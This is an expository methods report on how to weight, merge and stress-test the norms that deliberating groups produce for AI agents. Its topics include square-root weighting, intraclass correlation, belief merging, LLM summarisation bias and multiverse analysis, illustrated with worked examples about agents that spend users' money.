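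Discussion can make people's preferences correlated. In another of Kirsch's models, people tend to vote as the majority around them does. Square-root weights remain best while this pull is weak, but beyond a certain strength the best weights are again proportional to size. Grimmett (2018), in *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems*, likewise traces the square root to the assumption that people vote independently and uniformly at random, which fits poorly when they have spent a weekend persuading each other.

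A more basic problem is that a group that reports 80 votes for and 20 against has given its actual margin rather than cast a block vote. As *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) explains, if *k* of *N* citizens support a proposal, their representative's vote should carry a weight equal to the actual margin, |2*k* − *N*|. An expected margin is useful only when the actual one is unknown. In the example, the large group has a margin of 320 against the norm and the small one has a margin of 60 for it. Together they have a margin of 260 against among 1,700 people, or 42% support, which is the same as counting participants.

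Square-root weights could therefore help an analyst who has only the verdicts of communities in which everyone voted. If only a sample of each community took part, *N* should be the community's population, not the number of participants. Penrose's argument does not support averaging *percentages* with square-root weights, the method that produced the 48% in the table.

### CoVal's fourth root

OpenAI's CoVal dataset, in which participants rated criteria for chatbot responses, appears to offer a precedent for the fourth root. To score a response, Hitzig and colleagues add up a contribution from every criterion that it satisfies, then divide by the highest achievable score. Each contribution is

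mean rating × (number of raters)^¼

Suppose 16 people rate a ready-made criterion and give it an average of 4. It contributes 4 × 2 = 8. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 9 contributes 9 × 1 = 9, which is slightly more. If the ratings were added up instead, the participant's criterion would count for far less (9 against 64). On average, about 17 people took part per prompt, so a ready-made criterion typically gets about twice the weight of a participant's own criterion with the same mean rating.

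CoVal's method counts every participant's rating equally within each criterion, and uses the fourth root only to set how much that criterion counts against other criteria. It doesn't take a weighted average of groups. If the 1,700 people in the example had all rated one norm, the method would have averaged their ratings person by person before applying the root, so it doesn't support the 53% in the table.

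Hitzig and colleagues say the root gives more weight to widely rated criteria "with diminishing returns". They don't claim it is the best choice, and they recommend showing results under other weightings or for separate subgroups when participants disagree.

Any weight that grows more slowly than size also lets a group gain influence by being split. If the small group's organiser reports it as four groups of 25, each with 80% support, its total square-root weight doubles from 10 to 20. Pooled support rises from 48% to 53%, which gives the norm a majority. Equal weights per group are even easier to exploit. An analyst who uses either method must define what counts as one group before seeing any results.

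### People who deliberated together

Size is also a misleading guide to how much evidence a group provides, because people who deliberated together don't give independent answers. Fu, Samii and Wang (2026), in *Inference for Group Interaction Experiments*, distinguish two reasons for this: members of an existing group, such as a congregation, may be alike before they deliberate, and members of any group may influence each other once they do. Assigning people to groups at random removes the first source of similarity but not the second.

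The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) measures the similarity:

ICC = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

It is 0 if people in the same group are no more alike than people in different groups, and 1 if everyone in each group gives the same answer. Survey statisticians use it to calculate a *design effect*, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of an estimate. For groups of equal size *m*, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an approximation from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on sampling:

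design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Dividing the number of participants by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent people whose answers would carry as much information. For 300 participants:

| Group size | Groups | ICC of 0.02 | ICC of 0.15 | ICC of 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 50 | 273 | 171 | 133 |
| 12 | 25 | 246 | 113 | 80 |
| 30 | 10 | 190 | 56 | 36 |

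Adding members to a group soon does little to increase its effective size, which approaches 1/ICC, where ICC is the intraclass correlation. With an ICC of 0.15, a single group always counts for fewer than seven independent people, however large it is. Spada and Peixoto advise treating each group as a single cluster, and this limit quantifies the effect of that clustering.

The right ICC for a deliberation on AI norms is uncertain. Carman and colleagues found values mostly below 0.02 in the American health trial, where participants answered a survey individually. An ICC of 0.02 would widen margins of error by about 10% in their groups of 12 and by 23% in a panel of 27.

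Other estimates are higher. *Links Between Behavior Change Techniques and Mechanisms of Action* (Connell, Carey and colleagues, 2018) randomly assigned 105 experts to five groups of 21, who rated theoretical claims about how behaviour changes. On the 52 claims that all five groups rated, no ICC was above 0.10 before an online discussion, but some reached 0.26 afterwards. For one of the two claims that every group discussed, the ICC rose from 0.01 to 0.24, which would make the 100 experts who gave final ratings worth about 18 independent people. For the other, it rose only from −0.02 to 0.08. This evidence is limited because the claims were about theory, the response options changed between rounds, and five groups are too few to estimate an ICC precisely. Still, the experts answered individually, as in the health trial, so private answers don't guarantee a low ICC.

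The figures from Fu and colleagues are higher again, at 0.18 to 0.39. They come from an experiment by Mendelberg and colleagues in which groups of five chose a principle for redistributing income. The figures measure how long women spoke and how often they raised concerns such as the care of children, not the opinions people held at the end, so an analyst shouldn't use them in a calculation about votes. Still, when Fu and colleagues simulated 200 people in randomly formed groups of four that influenced each other, 95% intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true value only 82% of the time.

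Evidence from deliberative polls is more reassuring. *Deliberative Distortions?* examines 21 of them, with 5,736 people in 372 small groups. Opinions within a group became more alike in 59.5% of cases, but the standard deviation shrank by only 0.013 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Organisers assigned people to these groups at random, gave them balanced briefings and collected their answers anonymously.

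Spread within groups doesn't prove that ICCs in deliberative polls are low, because a group can keep its internal spread while everyone in it moves the same way. If the standard deviation is 0.23 within groups and 0.10 across group averages, the ICC is about 0.16.

Groups of like-minded people are a harder case. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie brought together residents of mostly liberal Boulder, Colorado, and, separately, residents of conservative Colorado Springs. After discussing climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, members of each group agreed more with each other, and the two cities were further apart. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that even anonymous opinions became more alike. An intraclass correlation (ICC) calculated across both cities would include the difference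 between them, so an analyst who wants a margin of error for Boulder should compare only groups within Boulder.

If the organisers recorded who sat in which room, the analyst can estimate the intraclass correlation (ICC) or fit a model that allows for differences between rooms, as Nesta did for its 36 workshops. Otherwise, reporting margins of error for several plausible ICC values is safer than assuming the ICC is zero.

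Dividing participants into rooms can also change precision weights enough to reverse a majority. Suppose the large group met in 40 rooms of 40, the small group met in 20 rooms of five, and the ICC was 0.15 in both. The large group's effective size falls from 1,600 to 234, and the small group's from 100 to 63. The precision-weighted result rises from 43% to 51%. That may be a reasonable statistical estimate if both groups measure the same thing, but people shouldn't have less political influence just because the organiser put them in a larger room. If the aim is to give people an equal say, the ICC should affect the margin of error and not the weights.

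### Weighting by quality

One could give more weight to a group that deliberated well. The best-known measure of deliberation quality is the *Discourse Quality Index*, which Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003. Coders use it to score what each speaker says. The version in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) covers how fully speakers justify their positions and what kind of reasons they give; their respect for groups of people, for others' demands and for counterarguments; their efforts to build consensus; and their general engagement.

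Language models can now do such scoring with little human effort. *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026) uses several models to write and apply the scoring rules, and treats agreement between the models as a sign that the rules are reliable. If the models agree, another model would probably give a similar score, but they could all be applying the same mistaken standard of good deliberation.

The content of the index is also open to dispute. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that it captures how participants talk, "not whether they reason together", and cites research in which respectful, well-facilitated discussions failed to improve people's understanding. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025) mentions other measures, including a listening quality index and a deliberative reasoning index. An analyst who used one of these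 instead might rank the same groups differently.

Weighting groups by quality also makes their weights depend on procedure again. *Small Differences that Matter* (Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville 2014) compared three ways of structuring a discussion in Geneva about political rights for foreigners. Opinions changed most when participants did not have to state a position at the start, but that format also produced poor discussion, no measurable learning and the strongest group influence, so a quality weight would have counted against it. In the American student forum, Goyal and colleagues found that good reasons strengthened the link between what a group said and how its opinions moved, but new information did not. A weight based on justification would therefore have favoured the groups that discussion swayed most.

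Participants' own assessments are easier to collect but may not distinguish between groups. In Nesta's trial, participants rated quality 4.76 out of 5 on average. A workshop rated 4.9 would get only 7% more weight than one rated 4.6. To reverse the 42% result in the example, people in the small group would need more than five times the quality weight of people in the large one.

### The missing yardstick

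Risk analysts weight people by performance when they combine experts' estimates of uncertain quantities, such as the failure rate of a component. In Cooke's Classical Model, the experts first answer *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes how these answers are scored for calibration and informativeness. Calibration measures how accurately experts state their uncertainty. About nine in ten of a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges contain the true answer. Informativeness is higher when the ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, so an expert with a calibration of 0.6 and an informativeness of 1.0 gets three times the weight of one with 0.1 and 2.0.

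Even in expert elicitation, the case for unequal weights is contested. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that an influential comparison with equal weights judged the methods using the same seed questions and scores that had set the weights. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) adds that the answers to seed questions may share a common cause. If one unexpected event affects several answers, experts can look badly calibrated for what amounts to a single mistake.

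Analysts can't write seed questions about value judgments, because value judgments have no known answers. They could test participants on related facts instead, but this would largely favour procedures that teach more facts. In the health trial, scores on a knowledge test rose by 17.2 percentage points on the three-day panels and by 8.1 among people who only read. Weighting people by how much they learned would give the average panellist about twice the say of the average reader, and would give little say to anyone who already knew the facts.

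Someone can also know more about AI agents without having a better claim to decide how much control users should keep. Their knowledge is a good reason to trust their estimate of how often agents make mistaken payments, but the people who would lose the money have at least as strong a claim to decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

Quality is more defensible as a condition of entry than as a weight. The analyst can require balanced information, a chance for everyone to speak and a recorded vote, then give no extra weight to groups that exceed these standards. This still requires judgment, but a group can check whether it met a published condition much more easily than it can dispute a weight of 0.83.

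### Communities or persons

Once the weights no longer depend on quality, the main dispute is whether to give equal weight to each community or to each person. The argument for weighting communities equally is that a small community may have to live with a norm that larger ones choose without understanding its effects there. If weights depend only on population, the small community could lose every vote. Some federations accept this reasoning. Each American state, for example, has two senators, whatever its population.

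The reply is that communities have interests only through their members. If each group gets equal weight, each person in the small group counts as much as 16 people in the large one. The norm passes with 60%, although 980 of the 1,700 participants voted against it. Equal weights also ignore minorities inside the large group. Its 640 supporters of the norm are outnumbered by 320 within the group, but they are over six times the small group's entire membership. Someone must also decide what counts as a community, and a different division would produce different minorities to protect.

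Putting the weights to a democratic vote, as Bachmann and colleagues suggest, doesn't settle the dispute, because that vote must also be weighted. The larger community would presumably prefer to weight it by number of people.

When a single default applies to everyone, the reply is stronger, and weighting by population is the natural starting point. The argument for communities better supports limiting what a majority can impose. Averaging with equal weights does this poorly, because it gives a small community influence but doesn't guarantee it protection. A developer could instead let communities choose their own settings, or require a default to have a minimum level of support in each community.

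Requiring a minimum level of support from every group favors the default, meaning the option that applies when a proposal fails. Suppose a developer proposes that agents must ask before they pay, and the proposal needs support from half of each group. The large group blocks it. If the developer had proposed that agents may pay without asking, the small group would have blocked that. Agents have to do one or the other, so the developer would have to justify the default separately.

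## Merging written principles and recommendations

Weighting requires numbers, and a group that submits an agreed text has usually supplied none. To merge texts, the analyst has to match sentences in which different groups ask for the same thing, then write something that the groups would recognise as theirs. Researchers combined similar statements by hand for the American public constitution and with language models for CoVal. Both projects started from short statements with individual votes or ratings attached, whereas agreed texts are longer, contain more conditions, and often record a bargain.

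### From sentences to claims

Suppose that three groups discussed AI agents that can spend a user's money, and that each handed over one norm.

- Group F: "An agent should ask before it spends money, unless the user has already approved that kind of purchase."
- Group G: "An agent should ask before any payment above $50."
- Group H: "Users should be able to set a spending limit, and an agent should not interrupt them about payments below it."

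The analyst starts by splitting each text into claims that a group could accept or reject separately. F and G each made one claim. H made two, one about setting a limit and one about not interrupting. The analyst should link each claim to its original sentence and to any claims the group adopted with it, because H's members may have accepted silent payments only in return for the limit.

Next, the analyst matches claims that mean the same thing. If all three norms were filed under "Users should control what agents spend", that principle would appear to have unanimous support, but the support would settle little about what an agent should do. The analyst can check this by asking what each norm would require of an agent in particular cases. Here the user has set a limit of $100.

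| Payment | Group F | Group G | Group H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $30 for something new | Ask | Not covered | Don't ask |
| $80 for something new | Ask | Ask | Don't ask |
| $120 for something new | Ask | Ask | Not covered |
| $120 for a bill the user approved in advance | No need to ask | Ask | Not covered |

A developer might record all three groups under the general heading and then write the rule as "Agents must ask before spending money". Group H would then be counted as supporting a rule that contradicts its own norm.

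All three groups probably do accept the general claim, but it doesn't settle what an agent should do about an $80 payment. Under a stricter test, two claims match only if there is no realistic case in which an agent could follow one and break the other. No two of the three norms match under this test. However, F and G both want an agent to ask about a new purchase that costs more than $50 and exceeds the user's limit, and H's norm does not rule this out. Since no group wrote this combined rule, the analyst should ask all three whether they accept it.

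The analyst's table needs a column for conditions and exceptions, because people cut these first when they shorten a text. It needs another for the strength of the verb, because letting cautious users switch on a prompt is compatible with "agents may pay without asking" but not with "agents must pay without asking." For each conflict, the analyst should also record a case that reveals it, such as the $80 payment.

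The last column lists which groups considered the claim, so that a group that never discussed spending limits isn't counted as rejecting them.

### Grading confidence in a merged finding

*Qualitative evidence synthesis* is a family of methods that health researchers use to combine studies that report words instead of numbers, such as interviews about why patients stop taking a medicine. In one method, thematic synthesis, reviewers code each study's findings line by line, group the codes into descriptive themes, and then develop analytical themes that go beyond the individual studies' conclusions. In another, meta-ethnography, reviewers try to express each study's ideas in the terms of the others. Where the studies contradict each other, they describe the contradiction and try to explain it.

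Analytical themes are the hardest part to borrow. A reviewer may propose that patients skip pills to regain a sense of control, even if no patient put it that way. Other researchers can dispute that interpretation. But an analyst's insight doesn't give authority to a norm that no group adopted. Someone merging norms should stop at descriptive themes or take the new wording back to the groups.

Reviewers often grade their findings with a tool called GRADE-CERQual. They start by assuming high confidence in a finding, then lower it to moderate, low or very low if they have concerns about any of four components. The right-hand column, which is not part of the tool, adapts these components to merged norms.

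| Component | Question about a review finding | Question about a merged norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methodological limitations | Could flaws in the studies have affected it? | Did the groups hear balanced information and close fairly? |
| Coherence | Does it fit the data, including awkward cases? | Does it fit every group's text, including the exceptions? |
| Adequacy | Are the data rich and plentiful enough? | How many groups considered it, and did they give reasons? |
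| Relevance | Do the people and settings match the review's question? | Do the people and procedures match the target? |

The grade measures how well a finding represents the evidence, so a developer shouldn't treat it as a level of support. The finding "Agents must ask before spending money" would score lower on coherence because of H, while "The groups disagree about payments below the user's limit" could receive a high confidence grade.

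### Recommendations from eleven climate assemblies

There is a precedent in climate policy for comparing texts on a larger scale. *Citizens call for sufficiency and regulation* (Lage, Thema and colleagues, 2023) compared the recommendations of eleven citizens' assemblies, ten of them national (counting Scotland separately from the United Kingdom) and one for the European Union. The assemblies had between 30 and 200 members, and their reports ran from 16 to 556 pages in four languages.

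The researchers coded each recommendation to measure how often assemblies favoured *sufficiency*. They define this as reducing consumption and production in absolute terms by changing social practices, while making sure everyone has enough. For example, sufficiency includes repairing a washing machine instead of replacing it, but not building a more efficient one.

| Question | Possible codes |
| --- | --- |
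| Is it sufficiency? | Purely; partly, with another strategy; no |
| Which sector? | Farming and food; buildings; mobility; production and consumption; cross-sectoral |
| Which instrument? (several allowed) | Regulation; fiscal; economic; voluntary agreement; information; education; research; other; not specified |
| Which type of sufficiency? | Substitution; reduction; ensuring that basic needs are met (dropped from the results) |

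One author read and coded each country's documents in the original language. A second author coded the same documents again, and the two met to settle their differences. The paper doesn't report how often they disagreed, which would have shown how much the results depend on the coder.

Of 860 recommendations on reducing emissions, 332 (39%) involved sufficiency. Most of the team had already coded the energy and climate plans that EU governments must submit, so they could compare citizens with governments. In the eight countries with both kinds of document, sufficiency accounted for 40% of the assemblies' recommendations (240 of 596) but only 8% of government policies (66 of 812).

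The same people applied the same definition to both sets of documents, so a fivefold gap is unlikely to be an accident of coding. It may still be partly an effect of the procedure because, as Lage and colleagues point out, governments filled in a template with chapters on renewable energy and efficiency but none on sufficiency.

The figures are less useful for finding out what the assemblies jointly asked for. The word "sufficiency" appears in only two of the eleven sets of documents, 31 times in the French one and once in the Austrian one. The researchers supplied the category, which is broad enough to include a frequent-flyer tax (supported by 78% in Scotland), a four-day week to cut commuting (93% in Spain), a ten-year minimum warranty on appliances (91% in Germany) and investment in railways. Someone could support the warranty and oppose the flight tax. The 332 recommendations therefore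 show how often assemblies chose a certain kind of policy, which was the paper's question, but not that they agreed on any one policy.

Counting recommendations also gives the most weight to the assemblies that wrote the most. France's assembly contributed 59 of the 332 and Ireland's four. The French members had eight sessions over a year and a half, all on climate, while the Irish members had two weekends on climate because they also covered four other topics. The share within each assembly, which ranged from 13% in Denmark to 63% in Luxembourg, is a fairer comparison.

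Lage and colleagues also report an average approval rate of 93% for 306 of the sufficiency policies. To calculate it, they had to reconcile several closing rules.

| Assembly | How members decided | What entered the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, Scotland, Spain | Majority vote | The published percentage |
| Austria, Luxembourg | Consensus | 100% or close to it |
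| United Kingdom, votes on single policies | Five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" | The share who agreed, leaving out "don't mind/unsure" |
| United Kingdom, choices between options | Preferences | Nothing |
| European Union | At least 70% approval, with no exact figures | Nothing |
| Finland | Statements on measures the government had already drafted | Nothing |

Leaving out unsure voters can turn a minority into a majority. With 40 people in favour, 30 against and 30 unsure, approval rises from 40% to 57%. Recording consensus as 100% approval probably matters less, because even if a quarter of the 306 policies came from Austria and Luxembourg, the rest would still have to average about 91%.

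Selection is a bigger problem, because assemblies mostly publish the proposals that survived, and the researchers deleted entries with less than 50% approval. If an assembly rejected nine proposals for reducing consumption and passed a tenth with 95%, its average by this method would be 95%. The 93% measures how strongly members backed the recommendations they had decided to make, not their support for sufficiency in general. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't calculate support for a principle by averaging approval of the norms that groups chose to adopt.

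### A global assembly and its local counterparts

The organisers of the 2026 Global Assembly on Food and Climate had to relate an assembly of 105 people from about 60 countries to community assemblies, which people organised for themselves in their own areas. Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* describes how the 105 members were chosen. An algorithm picked random points on the world map, favouring populous places and slightly over-representing regions vulnerable to climate change. A community organisation near each point recruited five to ten candidates. A second algorithm then chose one person per point so that the members together resembled the world's population in characteristics such as age, gender and education. The members met online for 42 hours between January and March 2026.

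The organisers of the Global Citizens' Assembly kept the *22 Calls to Action*, produced by its 105 lottery-selected members, as a separate document rather than averaging them with the community assemblies' results. They credit the lottery-selected assembly with legitimacy from random selection, long duration and professional facilitation, and the community assemblies with involving far more people and prompting local action. A series of reports called Deep Dives then draws on the calls, insights from local assemblies, expert exchanges and an analysis of over 7,000 participatory processes.

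Keeping the calls separate was a good decision because readers can still see what the 105 members agreed to. The combined findings are much more general. Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (2026), by Rich Wilson of the Iswe Foundation, describes two of the assembly's positions: at least three quarters of farm subsidies should reward sustainable practice, and governments should phase down industrial animal food production. *Climate and food from a global perspective*, from Mehr Demokratie, a German association that campaigns for citizen participation, lists four "directions of action" that recurred across all the sources, including "Put farming communities at the centre of transition" for farming. A meeting of livestock farmers could endorse that direction and still vote against both positions.

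A British project also combined the results of its two processes in a general finding. For *Citizen Mandate for Change* (2025), the Food, Farming and Countryside Commission ran more than 20 hours of workshops and supplied a toolkit for over 70 community-led conversations. It reports from both that food is "a connecting, not a polarising subject". This may well be true, but it doesn't show whether participants in the workshops and the community-led conversations wanted the same policies.

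The global assembly also shows why an analyst should ask for the vote behind a "consensus". The organisers write that members reached consensus on the calls, and Wilson reports that each passed with at least 85% support. If all 105 members voted, up to 15 could have opposed any one call. An analyst who recorded support for these calls as 100%, as Lage and colleagues did for Austria and Luxembourg, could overstate it by almost 15 points.

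The views of local assemblies may differ from the calls because the groups followed different procedures. According to Wilson, support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal production shifted by 29 points during the deliberations, so a village that met for one evening might differ from the global assembly simply because it had less time. The groups are also not always independent. Global Citizens' Assembly describes a member, Anna Mbabazi, who took the conversation home to her village in Uganda. This is a good way to spread deliberation, but if the village agreed with the calls, that would be weak evidence that another community had reached them separately.

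### Belief merging

*Belief merging* is a formal method from computer science for combining sets of rules or beliefs that contradict each other. The analyst records which norms each group accepts and rejects, and adds an *integrity constraint*, a condition that the merged set must meet whatever the groups prefer. The result is the set closest to the groups' own among those that meet the constraint. The usual measure of closeness is the Hamming distance, which Lang and colleagues define as the number of issues on which two sets of judgments differ.

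"Closest" can mean the smallest total distance or the smallest distance to the group that is furthest away. To see the difference, take three norms for agents that spend money:

- An agent may pay without asking.
- It must notify the user after every payment.
- The user can reverse any payment within a day.

Two groups accept all three. A third rejects all three, because its members want agents to ask first and consider the rest unnecessary.

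| Merged set | Distance from each of the two groups | Distance from the third group | Total | Largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three norms | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Any two | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Any one | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| None | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Minimising the total distance to the groups' sets keeps all three norms, as a majority vote on each norm would. Minimising the largest distance keeps only one or two of the norms, a result no group proposed. Six sets tie under this rule, and a common tie-break, which compares the next-largest distances, narrows them to the three that keep two norms.

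Some of these compromises are worse than either original position. With one pair, agents could pay without asking and users would be told afterwards but couldn't get their money back. The two groups that let agents pay without asking may have done so only because users could reverse the payments. An integrity constraint can express this by requiring both notification and reversal whenever agents may pay without asking. That leaves only one pair, in which agents ask first, notify the user afterwards and allow reversals. This is a sensible compromise, but the constraint largely determined it, so whoever writes the constraints has a lot of influence over the outcome. The constraints should come from the groups' stated reasons or from the law, and the developer should publish them.

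Minimising the largest distance protects a lone group from being outvoted on everything. It also ignores how many groups hold each view, so the result would be the same if a hundred groups accepted all three norms and one rejected them. A group can also gain by exaggerating its objections. Suppose the third group really objects only to payments without asking and is happy with both safeguards. If it reports this honestly, the same method and tie-break keep all three norms. If it pretends to reject everything, the result is the pair of safeguards, which is what it wanted. Minimising the total distance instead gives all three norms in both cases.

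Belief merging works well when a group's text doesn't mention a norm. It measures the distance to the nearest complete set of judgments compatible with that text, so either answer on the missing norm adds no distance. But each norm counts the same, however trivial, and duplicates can distort the result, as they do under the median rule. For a default that applies to everyone, minimising the total distance is easier to defend. The other version is a useful check. If it gives a different answer, at least one group is a long way from the proposed set, and the developer should find out why before outvoting that group.

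### Language models as mergers

Coding 860 recommendations by hand took a team of six. A language model can read thousands of contributions in minutes, but it may leave out some people's views. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 18 models summarise 3,000 written opinions they had collected from Americans on ten questions. To score the summaries, they trained a smaller model on 3,600 human assessments and tested it on another 900. Its scores run from 0 to 1 and include representativeness, which measures how well a summary captures a particular person's opinion.

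For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model represented those who answered yes less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, for which the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. When they divided the opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the minority doesn't explain the result.

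The people who felt alone in their views and the people whose reasoning was rare were mostly different, with an overlap below 10%. Some who felt alone had said fairly common things, such as that they needed more data about tariffs, while some whose reasoning was rare did not see themselves as unusual. Analysts merging norms need to watch for both groups, but the rare arguments are most likely to reveal a harm or an exception that nobody else noticed.

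The scores are approximate, since the scoring model's correlation with human judgments was modest, at about 0.48. The best general-purpose model's correlation was only about 0.20, so a developer shouldn't rely solely on an ordinary chatbot to judge whether its own summary is fair. Summaries stopped improving once the models had about 100 opinions to work from, so supplying a thousand at once has little benefit.

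Evidence on whether the order of the texts matters is mixed. Zhu and colleagues list order bias among their findings in the introduction but report no meaningful sensitivity to order in their results section. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found an effect when models summarised debates. Speakers in the middle tended to fare worse than those at the start, and telling the models to avoid this made no significant difference. Summarising sections of the debate first and then combining the summaries reduced the bias overall, but with only one intermediate level, the reported coefficients imply a stronger order effect for two of the five models. The two studies may disagree because speeches are longer than survey answers. Agreed texts from deliberating groups are probably more like speeches, so an analyst should shuffle them, run the merger several times and compare the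 results.

A prompt can also contain a voting rule that participants never see. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) gives a prompt for training a model to write a single consensus view. The model labels each opinion as agreeing, disagreeing or unclear, counts the labels and follows the majority. If exactly half agree and fewer than half disagree, the model is instructed to treat the outcome as disagreement. So if five out of ten opinions agree, two disagree and three are unclear, the "consensus" would be against the proposal. A rule that favours the status quo in a tie is defensible, but participants should know about it.

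Working out how common each opinion is before summarising is still a good idea. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) discusses a method in which a model does this. The method improved coverage of minority views in larger models but was less reliable in smaller ones, which had trouble counting. For norms, the analyst can go further and use the model only to propose matches between claims, citing the original sentence for each. People can check those matches one by one, which they can't do with a finished summary. The analyst can also plant a distinctive claim in one of the texts and see how often it appears in the merged text.

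In the position paper *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) defend machine synthesis, arguing that it supports human judgment without replacing it. That distinction is easy to maintain when people use a summary in their next round of discussion, but much harder if the model's wording becomes the rule, because choosing between "ask before spending" and "ask above the user's limit" is itself a judgment.

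An analyst can avoid rewriting by selecting from statements that participants wrote and voted on. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares ways of doing this on data from Remesh, the platform behind Global Dialogues. One condition it considers is *justified representation*. If *n* people voted and the analyst selects *k* statements, then any group of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve the same statement must include at least one person who approves a selected statement.

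Suppose 100 people vote and the analyst will select five statements. Eighty people approve the same ten statements, and the other 20 approve only an eleventh. Picking the five most popular would leave the 20 with no statement they approve. Justified representation requires the eleventh statement to be on the list, because the 20 are one-fifth of the voters and the list has five places. But if just one of the 20 also approves a statement that the majority likes, selecting that statement satisfies the condition, and the other 19 may still have no statement they approve. A stricter version requires each selected statement to represent about the same number of people. Hafid and colleagues developed a variant of this version that also avoids near-duplicates. It gave the best balance of representation and diversity for lists of up to about five statements, though no method was best on every criterion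 they measured.

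## Testing whether the merged result depends on procedure, and acting on the answer

Anyone who merges the judgments of several groups has to choose which groups to include, how to weight them and how to pool their judgments. Another analyst could reasonably choose differently, so a developer needs to know which norms would still be in the merged result under those other choices.

Researchers in many fields check this with *multiverse analysis*, which means running every reasonably defensible version of an analysis and reporting all the results. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes a closely related method, specification curve analysis, which orders the estimates and shows the choices behind each one. The number of versions grows quickly. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) presents 960 versions of one earlier study, which differ in the machine-learning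 model, the statistical test and other choices, though merging the judgments of a few groups requires far fewer.

### Four tests for one norm

Suppose six communities vote on the norm "An agent should ask before it pays", and the developer will adopt it if a majority is in favour.

| Community | Procedure | Participants | Population (millions) | Accept the norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Poll | 400 | 1 | 72% |
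| 2 | Poll | 300 | 1 | 66% |
| 3 | Evening workshop | 50 | 2 | 58% |
| 4 | Evening workshop | 50 | 1 | 54% |
| 5 | Two-day panel | 40 | 4 | 35% |
| 6 | Two-day panel | 50 | 3 | 40% |

If every community has equal weight, average support is 54% and the norm passes. The analyst first leaves out one community at a time, and support stays between 51% and 58%, so no single community decides the outcome. The analyst then leaves out one format at a time. Without the polls, support falls to 47% and the norm fails. This table shows the results of repeating both tests under other weights.

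| Results included | Equal weight per community | Weight by participants | Weight by population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six | 54% | 65% | 47% |
| One community left out (six versions) | 51% to 58% | 59% to 66% | 45% to 54% |
| No polls | 47% | 47% | 43% |
| No workshops | 53% | 66% | 44% |
| No panels | 63% | 68% | 62% |

The last test is to change the pooling rule. The norm still passes if the analyst counts communities instead of averaging their percentages, because four of the six accept it. It also passes with a random-effects average, which is 56%. But it fails if the developer also requires at least 40% support in every community, because support in community 5 is below 40%.

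The norm passes in 20 of the 30 versions behind the table. That count is worth reporting, but it isn't the probability that the norm is acceptable. Leaving out one community at a time produces many similar versions, so an analyst could raise or lower the pass rate by adding more of one kind. Knowing which choices overturn the verdict is more useful. The charts in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) mark the three choices that most often invalidate each finding. *On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence* (2026) proposes mapping which combinations of choices leave a result unchanged when that result is a verdict instead of a number.

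The norm passes under all three weightings if we leave out the panels and fails under all three if we leave out the polls. But leaving out the panels also leaves out communities 5 and 6, which have seven million of the twelve million people. Their residents may dislike the norm for reasons unrelated to how they discussed it, and reanalyzing these six results can't rule that out.

### The crossed design

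An organiser can rule it out with a *crossed design*, in which each community goes through each procedure. If 70% accepted a norm in community A's poll and 40% accepted it on community B's panel, organisers would also hold a panel in A and a poll in B. Suppose they got these results.

| | Poll | Panel | Drop from poll to panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Community A | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Community B | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
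| A's lead over B | 10 points | 10 points | |

The procedure accounted for 20 points of the 30-point gap between A's poll and B's panel, and the community accounted for the other 10. A developer that attributed the whole gap to B's residents would have estimated the difference between the two communities at three times its actual size.

This calculation assumes that the people in the poll and on the panel are alike, so the organiser should recruit people who would accept either procedure and assign them at random.

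The split is this clean only because the panel lowered support equally in both communities. When a procedure has different effects in different communities, statisticians say procedure and community *interact*. The next table changes only the result from A's panel.

| Support on A's panel | Drop in A | Drop in B | A's lead in the polls | A's lead on the panels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
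| 65% | 5 | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| 35% | 35 | 20 | 10 | −5 |

If A's panel gives 65%, the 30 points can be divided in two equally valid ways: 20 for the procedure and 10 for the community based on B's poll, or 5 for the procedure and 25 for the community based on A's panel. An analyst could average the two answers, but publishing all four poll and panel percentages is more informative. If A's panel gives 35%, A is friendlier to the norm than B in polls but less friendly on panels, so which community likes the norm more depends on the procedure.

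Interactions are also hard to detect. With 100 independent people for each of the four results, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points for the panel's average effect but about 19 for the difference between its effects in A and B. Halving either margin takes four times as many people. Because panellists influence each other, the real margins would be wider, and each community would need several panels.

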